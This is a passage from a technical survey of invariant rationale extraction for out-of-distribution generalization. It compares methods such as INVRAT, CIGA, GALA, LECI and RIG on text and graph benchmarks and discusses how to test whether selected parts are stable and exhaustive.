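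The beer experiment has a more natural shift. Chang and colleagues trained on reviews whose aspect scores were easy to predict from one another, and validated on the half where they were hardest to predict. They compared INVRAT with Lei and colleagues' extractor and with 3PLAYER, an earlier method that also tries to leave no label information in the unselected words. Across three aspects and three rationale lengths, INVRAT agreed best with the human annotators in eight of nine comparisons, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. But it had the highest validation accuracy in only two and tied for it in a third.

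For palate, as for appearance, 3PLAYER nearly matched INVRAT's accuracy with 20-word rationales, although most of the words it chose were about something else. The share of INVRAT's palate words that came from relevant passages fell from 44.0% in 20-word rationales to 26.5% in 30-word ones. Chang and colleagues held out no brands and did not compare P(Y | Z) between environments, so the experiment is better evidence that INVRAT chooses relevant words than that those words predict equally well in every environment.

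*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applied INVRAT to about 86,000 tweets labelled toxic or non-toxic. Detectors trained on such data often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority or use African American English. One version of the model defined environments by whether a tweet contained certain words, and another by the dialect that a separate model assigned to the tweet. The table gives the false positive rate, the percentage of non-toxic tweets that the model flags as toxic.

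| Group of tweets | Ordinary training | Listed words removed | INVRAT, environments by word | INVRAT, environments by dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive mention of a minority | 8.4 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Offensive term for a minority | 81.0 | 78.6 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Other offensive words | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| African American English | 16.9 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Both versions more than halved the false positives for non-offensive mentions, while the overall F1 for detecting toxic tweets fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Deleting the listed words before training greatly increased false positives for these mentions. The other gains are smaller, and the word-based version did worse than ordinary training on African American English. All the figures for offensive minority terms are consistent with a test group of 14 non-toxic tweets. If that is its size, the fall from 81.0%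 to 71.4% amounts to one or two tweets per run.

All the groups appeared in both the training and the test data, so this did not test new environments. False positive rates also don't measure P(Y | Z). They can vary between groups that write different kinds of harmless tweets, even if the rationale is invariant. Chuang and colleagues note that the extractor tends to select no words from plainly harmless tweets. A more direct check would take the tweets with no selected words and compare how often annotators called them toxic in each dialect, then repeat the comparison with a dialect left out of training.

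### Synthetic graphs, where the answer is known

In GOOD-Motif, a synthetic dataset from the *GOOD* benchmark, the invariant part is by construction the motif, as in the graphs of Wu and colleagues. One test uses a type of base absent from the training data. Another uses graphs larger than those in training. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) reports 6 to 45 nodes for the training graphs and 68 to 155 for the test graphs.

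Invariance holds by design here, so a low score can only mean that the method failed. On the simpler two-piece graphs, several methods came close to the oracle when the invariant signal was stronger. Results on GOOD-Motif are worse. The table gives test accuracy in percent from two papers, with a dash where a paper does not report a method.

| Method | New base, Gui and colleagues | New base, Yao and colleagues | Larger graphs, Gui and colleagues | Larger graphs, Yao and colleagues |
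|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.9 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 51.7 |
| DIR | 34.4 | 62.1 | 43.1 | 52.3 |
| GSAT | 62.3 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| CIGA | 37.8 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| LECI | 84.6 | – | 71.4 | – |
| PrunE | – | 91.5 | – | 66.5 |

DIR, GSAT and CIGA mostly score close to ERM or below it, although all three try to find the kind of subgraph that these graphs contain. LECI and PrunE do much better, and on new bases PrunE nearly reaches the 92.1% that Gui and colleagues report for an oracle. The LECI and PrunE results each come from the paper that introduced the method. The scores reported for DIR and for CIGA on new bases also differ by about 30 points between papers.

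Gui and colleagues made a harder version in which the size of the base also depended on the motif (FIIF) or on the label (PIIF). LECI scored 77.7% in the FIIF case, compared with 37.2% for ERM. In the PIIF case it scored 69.4%, compared with 68.3% for IRM, and results varied between runs by 8 to 10 points. Gui and colleagues suggest that the stronger link between the remainder and the label makes LECI's relaxed condition on the remainder less effective.

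### Molecules and sentences from real data

For real molecules, nobody knows the true rationale. A common test is GOOD-HIV, where the label is whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication and the environments differ in scaffold or size. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* describes the scaffold as a structural base that does not determine whether the molecule inhibits replication. For a study of invariant subgraphs, that is an assumption to test. In DrugOOD, another benchmark, the label is whether a molecule binds to a target protein, and the data are split by assay, scaffold or size.

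Chen, Bian and colleagues compared GALA with other methods on six DrugOOD molecule datasets, one dataset of sentences stored as graphs, and CMNIST-sp, a graph version of the coloured digits. The table gives average scores in percent, which combine ROC-AUC for the molecules with accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Method | All eight datasets | Without CMNIST-sp |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.8 | 72.1 |
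| GREA | 62.4 | 69.4 |
| GSAT | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| GIL | 63.7 | 71.0 |
| CIGA | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| GALA | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Oracle | 85.4 | 87.9 |

GALA beats ERM by 7.8 points on average across all eight datasets, but by only 2.2 points without CMNIST-sp, where GALA scored 68.9% and ERM 21.6%. The colours in the CMNIST-sp validation data were reversed as in the test data, so every method's settings could be chosen using the same shift it was tested on. On the other seven datasets, GALA closes about a seventh of the gap between ERM and the oracle. It has the best score on each of them, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but GREA, GSAT and GIL have lower average scores than ERM.

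*Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also contains the barbiturate example, reports a comparison less favourable to GALA. The table gives the reported ROC-AUC on GOOD-HIV in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The paper's own method, DEROG-v2, predicts from an inferred environment as well as a rationale.

| Method | Scaffold, covariate shift | Scaffold, concept shift | Size, covariate shift | Size, concept shift |
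|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0 (1.0) | 67.2 (2.4) | 63.1 (2.8) | 61.9 (4.3) |
| IRM | 71.1 (1.3) | 64.1 (2.3) | 67.9 (1.1) | 70.9 (7.6) |
| DIR | 70.7 (0.7) | 68.6 (1.8) | 60.3 (2.8) | 76.7 (2.8) |
| GSAT | 71.0 (1.4) | 68.2 (1.4) | 63.8 (1.4) | 63.9 (7.0) |
| CIGA | 69.2 (1.0) | 69.9 (0.6) | 61.8 (0.5) | 75.9 (1.3) |
| GALA | 68.0 (4.9) | 70.9 (4.2) | 60.8 (5.5) | 75.2 (2.5) |
| LECI | 72.5 (0.9) | 69.5 (1.4) | 64.9 (2.4) | 55.9 (2.8) |
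| DEROG-v2 | 76.9 (0.8) | 71.4 (1.5) | 70.5 (0.3) | 80.7 (8.4) |

DIR, CIGA and GALA all score below ERM under covariate shift but beat it by 13 to 15 points under concept shift in size. This makes sense if ERM relies on a link between size and activity. In *GOOD*'s causal diagram, the environment is associated with the label only under concept shift, so a method gains most there by ignoring an unstable link. Yao and colleagues also found a large gain over ERM in this setting for CIGA (73.6% against 63.3%), but not for IRM (59.9%).

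The pattern doesn't hold for sentences. On GOOD-SST2, a sentiment dataset split by sentence length, Xu and colleagues report 71.4% for ERM under concept shift, compared with 62.5% for DIR, 68.7% for CIGA and 67.7% for GALA. Under covariate shift, all three beat ERM's 78.9%, by between 0.7 and 2.4 points. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on more of its words than these methods keep, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

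Some entries in the table should be read with caution. GALA's deficit on scaffolds under covariate shift is 4.0 points, which is smaller than its own standard deviation of 4.9. The method iMoLD has the same score and standard deviation, 56.78 (1.41), on two datasets. One of them is GOOD-SST2 under covariate shift, where every other method scores above 75%, so that entry is probably a copying error.

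A method can also score well without finding a rationale. When Xu and colleagues inspected LECI on scaffolds under covariate shift, they found that it gave the same weight, 0.7068, to all 166,694 edges in the 4,108 test molecules. It scored slightly above ERM, but because it singled out no part of any molecule, the result is not evidence for or against an invariant subgraph.

### Why the comparisons disagree

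The GALA paper and Xu and colleagues' paper use different molecular datasets, so their tables do not strictly contradict each other. But even on the same dataset, reported scores for the baseline can vary more than scores for the methods do. On DrugOOD's EC50-Assay dataset, Chen, Bian and colleagues report 76.4% for ERM and Yao and colleagues report 64.9%, though their training, validation and test sets match in size. GALA's 77.6% is about one point above the first figure and almost 13 above the second.

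The choice of validation data can reverse the ranking of two methods. Gui and colleagues selected each model twice, using different validation molecules each time. On GOOD-HIV split by size, ERM beat CIGA by 61.7% to 58.2% when the validation molecules came from the training environments, but CIGA beat ERM by 62.6% to 57.3% when they came from other environments. LECI's score changed little, from 64.8% to 65.4%.

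Methods also receive different amounts of tuning. For GALA, Chen, Bian and colleagues searched over seven penalty weights, two kinds of assistant model, two ways of sorting the graphs and several rates of repeating the rarer group. They used a single penalty weight for GREA, after finding that other weights made no difference. They again gave IRM random halves of the data as environments, although DrugOOD has real ones. According to Xu and colleagues, LECI's settings for GOOD-SST2 give its independence penalties very small weights or none, so its lead on that dataset is weak evidence of whether those penalties help.

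The backbone network also affects the results. Yao and colleagues compared two common graph networks inside PrunE, and the more expressive one did better on all four datasets. They took many of their baseline scores from earlier papers that used the same type of backbone, which is a reasonable precaution but doesn't equalise the tuning. A fair comparison would use the same backbone, tuning budget and selection rule for every method. It would also include ERM with an extractor, since adding the extractor alone accounted for most of the gain on some synthetic graphs.

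### Invariant in training, different elsewhere

Passing an invariance test on the training environments doesn't ensure passing it on a new one. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) studied this with images in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. They call a network's internal representation invariant if a simple classifier cannot predict from it which environment an input came from. This is LECI's environment condition, which differs from requiring P(Y | Z) to be constant across environments.

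One experiment used images of three digits. Each digit had its own colour within an environment, and the colours changed between environments. Every method tested, including ERM, produced representations that were invariant across the training environments, but in nearly every case a classifier could still recognise the unseen environment from them. The error in predicting the digit in the unseen environment was usually above 80%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the environment. With one penalty strength, its invariance extended to the unseen environment and the error was 9%, the same as in training. Stronger penalties raised the training error.

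A second experiment tested tumour detection in 450,000 images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Invariance, measured by how poorly a classifier could tell the hospitals apart, was not correlated with error at an unseen hospital. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only the final classifier. ERM's error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, even though the network's representations differed clearly between hospitals. The frozen network also had a different architecture and pretraining, so the improvement may not be due to keeping the differences between hospitals. Accuracy at the validation hospital was almost uncorrelated with accuracy at the test hospital, so a single validation environment is a poor guide for choosing a model.

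Their way of breaking down the error is also useful for rationales. With the extractor frozen, one can train one predictor on the training environments, another on all environments together and a third on the new environment alone, then score all three on held-out examples from the new environment.

- If only the first does badly, one relation fits all the environments, but the training data did not reveal it. P(Y | Z) may be stable.
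- If the second also does badly and the third does well, the relation differs between environments, or the predictor is too simple to express a common one.
- If even the third does badly, the selected part contains little usable information about the label in the new environment.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

A pass means that P(Y | Z) is the same, within the chosen tolerance, across the environments tested, for rationales that occur in more than one of them. How well this result generalizes depends on the number of environments as well as the number of examples. A study with millions of images but one test hospital has tested only one new environment. Suppose the held-out environments are a random sample of those that matter, and the test never misses a failure. If one environment is tested and passes, up to 95% of the others could still fail, at the 95% confidence level. If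 five are tested and all pass, the limit is 45%, and with twenty it is 14%.

Passing the test also does not identify the rationale uniquely, since larger selections and even uninformative ones can be invariant. We therefore need separate evidence that Z predicts the label well. The test also does not show whether the rest of the input would improve the prediction.

A failure too large to be chance means that the part this extractor selects is not invariant across these environments, though a different part might be. The extractor may have picked a correlate, or it may have missed some of the cause, as with the smell record that was wrong 10% of the time. Repeating the test on rationales marked by people can distinguish these problems from a failure of the assumption, to the extent that the annotators are right. If the hand-marked rationales pass, the problem is in the extractor.

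If they fail as well, the next explanation to check is that people define the label differently across environments. Relabelling a few hundred examples from each environment by a single rule would reveal any large effect of these definitions. If prediction still differs between environments after relabelling, an unrecorded cause is a likely explanation, and no choice of words, atoms or columns from the existing data is sure to remove the difference.

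A drop in accuracy or ROC-AUC alone is much weaker evidence, because harder inputs, a badly trained predictor or an unlucky choice of model can each cause one. Most published comparisons report only these scores, which are useful for choosing a method but leave the invariance of the selected parts largely untested.

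## Measuring how much label information the remainder holds

A rationale can pass every stability test and still leave out words or atoms that would improve the prediction. Checking for this requires examining the remainder R, the part of the input that the extractor did not select. As before, Z is the selected part and Y is the label.

### Four losses to compare

The measurement requires a frozen extractor, which splits every input into Z and R, and three new predictors, one trained on R, one on Z and one on both. The predictors should have the same architecture and amount of tuning, and the one that gets both parts should be able to tell which words or edges belong to Z. Each predictor's log loss (cross-entropy) is then measured on examples that none of them has seen. A fourth loss comes from always predicting the base rate, which is each class's share of the labels.

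The base-rate loss minus the loss on R estimates I(Y; R), the label information the remainder carries on its own. The loss on Z minus the loss on Z and R together estimates I(Y; R | Z), the label information the remainder adds to Z. Exhaustiveness requires only I(Y; R | Z) to be zero. The table gives the ideal losses in bits for three binary cases with balanced labels.

| Case | Base rate | Remainder alone | Rationale alone | Both | Remainder adds |
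|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rationale equals the label, and the remainder copies it 90% of the time (FIIF) | 1 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smell sentence as rationale, verdict as remainder (PIIF) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.258 | 0.211 |
| Both parts are coin tosses, and the label is positive when they differ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A test on the remainder alone can't distinguish the first two cases. In the third, it detects no label information, even though the rationale is useless without the remainder.

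A predictor's expected loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty about the label, so poor training makes a single part look less informative than it is. The difference between two losses, however, can be too large or too small. If the predictor on Z is the less well trained of the two, the remainder will seem to add information that it doesn't contain. One control is to retrain the third predictor with remainders from other, randomly chosen inputs. Any improvement over Z alone in this control is an artefact of training.

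Detecting a small amount of added label information takes a large test set. Software usually reports log loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If the predictors are well calibrated and the remainder adds a small amount, m nats, the difference in loss on a single example has a variance of about 2m. With the same error risks as in the earlier calculation (5% for a false alarm, 80% power), the test needs roughly 16/m examples. The scaffold test set of GOOD-HIV, with 4,108 molecules, is large enough to reliably detect an addition of 0.004 nats, but not one of 0.001.

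### The shape of the hole

Removing the rationale leaves a gap, which can reveal the label even if the remaining words are pure noise. Chuang and colleagues' extractor tended to select nothing from plainly harmless tweets. Suppose such an extractor selects words from 90% of toxic tweets and 10% of harmless ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A predictor that sees only whether words are missing then gains 0.531 bits of information about the label.

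Graphs have the same problem. Deleting the bond to a hydroxyl group but keeping its atoms leaves a stray oxygen, from which the predictor can infer the hydroxyl group. Many extractors also keep a fixed share of the edges, so the number of edges in either part reveals the size of the whole graph. If size is linked to the label, both parts will predict the label, whichever atoms they contain. Tables are easier because dropping the same columns from every row leaves gaps that don't vary with the label.

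Training a predictor on the hole alone, with every remaining word replaced by the same placeholder, measures this leak. Closing the gaps in a text, or deleting atoms along with their bonds, reduces the leak but does not hide how much is missing. The comparison between "rationale" and "both" is less vulnerable if the predictor on Z also gets the positions of the selected words, because the hole then gives the "both" predictor no extra information.

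### Repeating the test in each environment

The remainder may add information about the label in one hospital or laboratory but none in another, or its relation to the label may reverse. Two versions of the test distinguish these cases. Training new predictors within each environment shows how much the remainder adds there. Applying predictors trained in one environment to another shows whether the relation stays the same.

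Suppose that in a new environment of the beer example, the verdict always contradicts the score, while the smell sentence still matches it 90% of the time. The two versions would then give very different results. A new predictor would have no loss, because the verdict would still determine the score. The predictor from the first environment would have the 1.536-bit loss calculated earlier, because it relies on a relationship between verdict and score that no longer holds.

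Pooling environments before the test would again let a scaffold predict activity only because it identifies the laboratory. Fitting predictors within each environment avoids this, as does giving the environment label to both the predictor that uses Z alone and the predictor that uses Z and the remainder.

*GOOD* contains a real-data example of an unstable signal, although it measures whole molecules and not a separate remainder. It created concept shift by size by selecting molecules with probabilities that depended on both size and activity and differed greatly between the training and test data. On a random split of the HIV molecules, ERM had a ROC-AUC of 80.9%. On the concept-shift split, it reached 88.1% on unseen molecules from the training distribution but only 44.8%, worse than guessing, on the test molecules. The 44.8% is for models chosen on validation molecules from the training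 distribution. The two splits' training sets also differ in size and composition, so the rise from 80.9% to 88.1% only roughly indicates how much the link between size and activity helped.

### CIGA's rationale and remainder have nearly equal losses

Xu and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on real graphs. CIGA divides a graph into two parts, and they measured the test loss of a prediction from each part. The last column below, added for comparison, assumes that the losses are in nats.

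| Test data | Rationale | Remainder | Loss of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold, covariate shift | 0.1035 | 0.1035 | 0.1035 if 2.1% of molecules are active |
| GOOD-HIV, size, concept shift | 0.2218 | 0.2220 | 0.2218 if 5.8% of molecules are active |
| GOOD-Twitter, length, covariate shift | 2.5274 | 2.4446 | 1.10 for equal probabilities |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two parts carry similar amounts of information about the label, which fits their theorem that a remainder can stay informative. Equal losses would support that conclusion only if both were clearly lower than the base-rate loss, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

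Active molecules are rare in the HIV data. An example in the documentation of DGL, a software library for graph neural networks, gives a ratio of 33.19 inactive molecules to each active one among the first 20,000, so about 2.9% are active. Always predicting that share would give an average loss of 0.132 nats on those molecules. The share may differ in GOOD's test sets. If 88 of the 4,108 molecules in the scaffold test set are active (2.1%), a constant prediction has the same loss as both of CIGA's outputs.

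CIGA's rationale probably contained some information, since Xu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 69.2% on this split. But a ROC-AUC at that level lowers log loss only slightly when so few molecules are active. Suppose the scores of active and inactive molecules follow bell curves of equal width, and 2.1% of the molecules are active. A perfectly calibrated predictor with that ROC-AUC would improve on the base-rate loss by about 0.005 nats, or 5%. Nearly all of the 0.1035 could therefore reflect how rare active molecules are, and the tie could mean that both outputs are almost constant. Counting the active molecules in each test set would show how close the outputs are to the base rate.

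The Twitter losses have a clearer problem. Qiu and colleagues describe GOOD-Twitter as having three classes, so giving each class a probability of one third produces a loss of 1.10 nats. Both of CIGA's outputs had more than twice that loss. CIGA still classified 57.5% of the test tweets correctly, which suggests that it was often confident when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also found, on two benchmark datasets, that CIGA's loss was low on the training data but high and diverging on validation data from other environments. The remainder's lower loss on Twitter may mean only that its wrong predictions were less confident. Before comparing losses, one should rescale each predictor's confidence using separate validation data.

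### CIGA trains the remainder to predict the label

A further question is whether CIGA's training made the losses similar. Its second version deliberately rewards label information in the remainder, and Chen and colleagues implement this with an extra term in the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(R)\; \mathbf{1}\big[\ell_i(Z) \le \ell_i(R)\big]$$

Here ℓᵢ(Z) and ℓᵢ(R) are the losses on graph i from its rationale and its remainder. The term counts the remainder's loss only on graphs where it is at least as high as the rationale's, so training pushes the remainder's loss down only until it is lower than the rationale's. This should make the two losses nearly equal on the training graphs, so similar losses on test graphs are unsurprising.

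The first version of CIGA has no such term. Xu and colleagues do not say which version they used, though having a prediction from the remainder suggests it was the second. The choice can matter, since the two versions score 34.8% and 39.4% on the coloured digits under concept shift in the results published with the GOOD software.

Even if both parts were equally informative, the remainder might add nothing, because both could contain the same information. Xu and colleagues did not train a predictor on both parts together, so their test concerns I(Y; R) and does not measure I(Y; R | Z). They also trained their predictors on data from the training environments, so a high loss on test molecules could mean either that the remainder has no label information there or that its relation to the label has changed.

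### Did the extractor split the graph?

LECI is supposed to give edges in the rationale weights near one and all other edges weights near zero. In the scaffold test set it gave every edge the same weight, 0.7068, so it didn't separate them at all. That is an extreme case, but Xu and colleagues found narrow ranges on other data too. The weights ran from 0.839 to 0.887 on GOOD-HIV under concept shift in size, from 0.904 to 0.977 on a DrugOOD dataset split by assay, and from 0.903 to 0.996 on GOOD-Twitter under concept shift.

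Xu and colleagues interpret this as LECI treating the whole graph as causal, which they say contradicts the presence of distribution shift. Under covariate shift there is no contradiction, because P(Y | X) stays the same and the whole graph is therefore an invariant selection, although not a useful explanation. A weight that is the same for every edge of every molecule may instead mean that the extractor failed to learn. The other cases are less clear, because small differences in weight can still rank the edges. In the size split, the average weight of 0.844 is close to the minimum, so a few edges may have clearly higher weights than the rest. Deleting the lowest-ranked edges and retraining the predictor would show whether the ranking is meaningful.

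These results are good evidence that LECI and CIGA did not produce the clean splits their designs call for. They are weak evidence that the molecules have no invariant part. An extractor can miss a part that exists, and no finite set of failed extractors covers every possible subgraph. Three checks help to separate the two explanations:

- Compare the extracted rationale with a random selection of the same size. If a predictor does equally well on both, the extractor has found nothing special.
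- Plant a known signal in the real data, as Chang and colleagues did with punctuation in film reviews. If the extractor misses a chemical group that fixes an artificial label, its failure on the real label means little.
- As with the stability test, have people mark the rationale, and compare the same losses for their selection.

### When people mark the rationale

Researchers tested models on incomplete inputs before they applied the idea to extracted rationales. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The hypothesis alone should not settle this, so a model that does well without the premise must be using a quirk in how people wrote the hypotheses. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) cites work from 2018 on hypothesis-only tests and on image models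 that rely on the background. It extends the approach to parts of texts that people had marked, and measures the effect in the original domain and in others.

They used 1,700 film reviews in which editors had changed only what was needed to reverse the sentiment. The changed words serve as the rationale. They also used longer film reviews in which people had highlighted passages, and natural language inference sentence pairs with highlighted words. In the training texts, they replaced either the marked words or the unmarked words with random words from the vocabulary. Then they trained a model and tested it on similar texts and on texts from other sources. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the marked words or all the unmarked words. SVM is a simple classifier based on word counts, while BERT and Longformer are pretrained language models.

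| Training data and model | Marked words replaced: same domain | Marked words replaced: new domain | Unmarked words replaced: same domain | Unmarked words replaced: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited film reviews, SVM | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Edited film reviews, BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Highlighted film reviews, SVM | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Highlighted film reviews, Longformer | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |
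| Sentence pairs, BERT | −19.7 | −21.3 to −31.5 | −6.2 | −2.3 to −5.5 |

For the reviews, the new domain is Yelp. For the sentence pairs, it is four other test sets.

The first row comes close to comparing the remainder, the rationale and both together. Trained on intact reviews, the SVM correctly classified 87.8% of film reviews and 79.9% of Yelp reviews. Trained without the marked words, it scored about 77% on film reviews but 51% on Yelp, which is near chance because half the Yelp reviews were positive. The remainder therefore held a lot of label information about film reviews, but almost none of it carried over to Yelp. Trained with the marked words intact and the others replaced, the SVM scored about 78% on film reviews and 81.4% on Yelp. Adding the remainder to the marked words raised accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews and lowered it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

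Replacing unmarked words improved accuracy in the new domain in only two of the five rows. In all five, though, replacing marked words hurt accuracy more in the new domain than in the original one, and replacing unmarked words hurt it less. This pattern did not appear when Kaushik and colleagues used words chosen by a model's attention or gradients instead of by people. So people seem to have picked out something more stable than the automatic methods did.

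These figures are not exact measurements. Unmarked words greatly outnumber marked ones in the reviews, so replacing them adds far more noise to training than replacing the marked ones. The sentence pairs have the opposite imbalance, because Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. The editors also had no reason to change every passage that supported the sentiment, so part of the true rationale may be unmarked. Accuracy also does not reflect information that changes only a predictor's confidence, as the verdict does in the beer example.

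The result also depends on which new domain is tested. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks. Similarly, a remainder that doesn't help predict sentiment on Yelp might help on another film site.

The edited reviews can also be used to break the remainder's link to the label. If a model trains on each original review together with its edited version, every unedited passage occurs once with each label, so the remainder alone carries no information about the label. "Horror", for example, appears equally often in the positive and negative versions of the same horror reviews. An SVM trained on 3,400 reviews of this kind scored 85.6% on Yelp, against 81.9% for one trained on 3,400 original reviews. BERT's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp and from 72.6% to 82.8% on tweets.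 Breaking the link therefore helped in these new domains, although the edited reviews may also help by giving clearer examples of sentiment.

### An imperfect record makes the remainder look informative

Kaushik and colleagues explain the general pattern with a linear model, which also shows a weakness of the four-loss test. In the model, a hidden variable influences both the rationale and the remainder, but only the rationale influences the label. The best predictor gives the remainder zero weight if the data record the rationale perfectly, but some weight if they record it with error, because the remainder then helps to reconstruct the true rationale.

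Suppose every causal coefficient is 1, and the hidden variable and each noise term have a variance of 1. If the rationale is recorded perfectly, the weights are 1 for the rationale and 0 for the remainder. Measurement error with variance 1 changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.2. Adding the remainder then lowers the average squared error from 1.667 to 1.6, a gain of about 0.03 bits, even though the true rationale is still exhaustive.

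An extractor that misses part of a sentence will have a similar effect. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that limited training data can also have this effect, because a network then learns only an imperfect representation of the text. A small positive result is therefore ambiguous. One way to investigate is to improve the record of selected words, for instance by correcting a sample by hand, and see whether the remainder's contribution shrinks. If it does not, the remainder probably has label information of its own.

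### Shared, unique and synergistic information

A remainder that predicts the label may repeat the rationale or complement it. Partial information decomposition divides the information that the two parts together provide about the label into four amounts. Redundant information is available from either part, as when two sentences both state the score. Unique information, which is counted separately for each part, is available from that part alone, as when one sentence states the score and the other describes the weather. Synergistic information is available only from both parts together, as when each part reports one of two coin tosses and the label is whether they differ.

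These amounts are related to the two quantities in the four-loss test:

$$I(Y; R) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique to } R$$

$$I(Y; R \mid Z) = \text{unique to } R + \text{synergistic}$$

Exhaustiveness requires both terms in the second line to be zero, while any amount of redundancy is harmless to it.

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) takes the remainder's unique information to be the smallest value that I(Y; R | Z) could have if each part kept its own relation to the label but their relation to each other could change. In the first environment of the beer example, the smell sentence and the verdict each match the score 90% of the time. They could therefore be identical without changing either one's relation to the score, so neither has unique information. The smell sentence provides 0.531 bits about the score,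 which the decomposition classifies as redundancy, and the verdict adds 0.211 bits, which it classifies as synergy. A researcher who looked only for unique information in the remainder would wrongly call the smell sentence exhaustive.

Halder and colleagues apply the decomposition to CIGA's training objective. They show that in the FIIF case, the true remainder has redundant information about the label but no unique information. CIGA's second version rewards all label information in the remainder, so it can pull parts of the rationale into the remainder. For the PIIF case, they add the objection discussed earlier that CIGA's limit on the remainder's information can force the wrong split when the remainder is the stronger signal.

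Their method, RIG, rewards only redundant information, together with the rationale's own information about the label. After an initial period of ordinary training, it alternates between two steps:

1. With the extractor frozen, train one encoder on the rationale and another on the remainder to produce matching outputs from which a classifier can predict the label. Whatever label information both can express is a rough lower bound on the redundancy.
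2. With those encoders frozen, change the extractor to improve the prediction from the rationale and increase the redundancy. This step also includes a contrastive term based on an assistant model's mistakes, as in GALA.

RIG's objective rewards redundancy between the selected text and the remainder, which encourages the extractor to move a spurious copy of the rationale into the remainder. But it also rewards splitting a rationale that repeats itself. If a reviewer praises the smell in two equivalent sentences, selecting both gives one unit of label information and no redundancy. Selecting only one gives the same label information plus one unit of redundancy, so the objective favours the incomplete selection.

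Halder and colleagues also decomposed the information in the labels predicted from the two parts. They used synthetic graphs with three classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%. The invariant signal in these graphs has strength 0.8, and the spurious signal has strength 0.9.

| Method | Accuracy, rationale (%) | Accuracy, remainder (%) | Redundant | Unique to rationale | Unique to remainder | Synergistic |
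|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALA | 76.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0.392 | 0 | 0 |
| CIGA, second version | 45.7 | 32.6 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.062 |
| RIG | 78.2 | 56.8 | 0.143 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.004 |

RIG's remainder predicts the label well above chance but adds almost no label information to the rationale's prediction. Adding CIGA's remainder roughly doubles the label information from the rationale's prediction, even though that remainder alone predicts the label no better than guessing. A test of remainder-only accuracy would therefore wrongly rank CIGA's rationale as more exhaustive than RIG's.

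The figures describe only the labels predicted from the subgraphs. GALA's objective does not train a predictor on the remainder, so an accuracy of exactly one third may be unrelated to how much label information the remainder holds, and a new predictor could find more.

The remainder's accuracy of 56.8% suggests that RIG does not successfully separate the invariant and spurious subgraphs, although Halder and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that it does. In the GALA experiments with these graphs, the spurious piece was no longer biased towards any label in the test data. If the same is true here, a remainder containing only the spurious piece should score about 33%. The accuracy above that would then have to come from pieces of the motif that RIG left behind, or from the shape of the hole left by the subgraph it removed.

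RIG's prediction results are good, but its lead is small. It scored 77.8% on these graphs, compared with 76.5% for GALA. When the invariant signal was weaker, RIG scored 65.6% and GALA 64.4%. Without the step that estimates redundancy, RIG's 77.8% fell to 77.0%, a drop of 0.8 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. The full method had the highest average on five of six DrugOOD datasets and on the coloured digits, but its lead exceeded its own standard deviation only on EC50-Scaffold. These results do not establish that the method works because it estimates redundancy.

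Other work uses the remainder to create new training examples. Yue and Zhang (2026) train a network to represent the rationale and the remainder differently, then combine rationales with remainders from several layers of the network to produce counterfactual examples (*Complement-aware Rationale Extraction Method for Graph Classification Tasks*). Like Wu and colleagues' recombined graphs, these examples have correct labels only if changing the remainder does not change the label. Making the two representations different does not ensure this. They can differ in form and still carry the same information about the label, and the remainder can add information that the rationale lacks.

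## Checking that the prediction rests on the selected part

The tests so far train new predictors on a frozen selection Z, so they don't show what the original model does with it. A good score can be misleading in two ways. The extractor can turn a meaningless word into a signal for the label Y by choosing when to select it, and the predictor can receive information from the remainder R, which should be hidden from it.

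### How selection creates a signal

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show a beer review from which an extractor like that of Lei and colleagues selected only a full stop. The predictor still correctly concluded that the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. They chose the example for its clarity, but the mechanism is general. Because the extractor has read the whole review, its choice of what to select can carry a lot of information about the score, even when the selected text carries none, as with a full stop, which occurs in positive and negative reviews alike.

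Let T be a word or mark that is independent of the label, and suppose that both labels are equally common. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid T \text{ selected}) = \frac{P(T \text{ selected} \mid Y{=}1)}{P(T \text{ selected} \mid Y{=}1) + P(T \text{ selected} \mid Y{=}0)}$$

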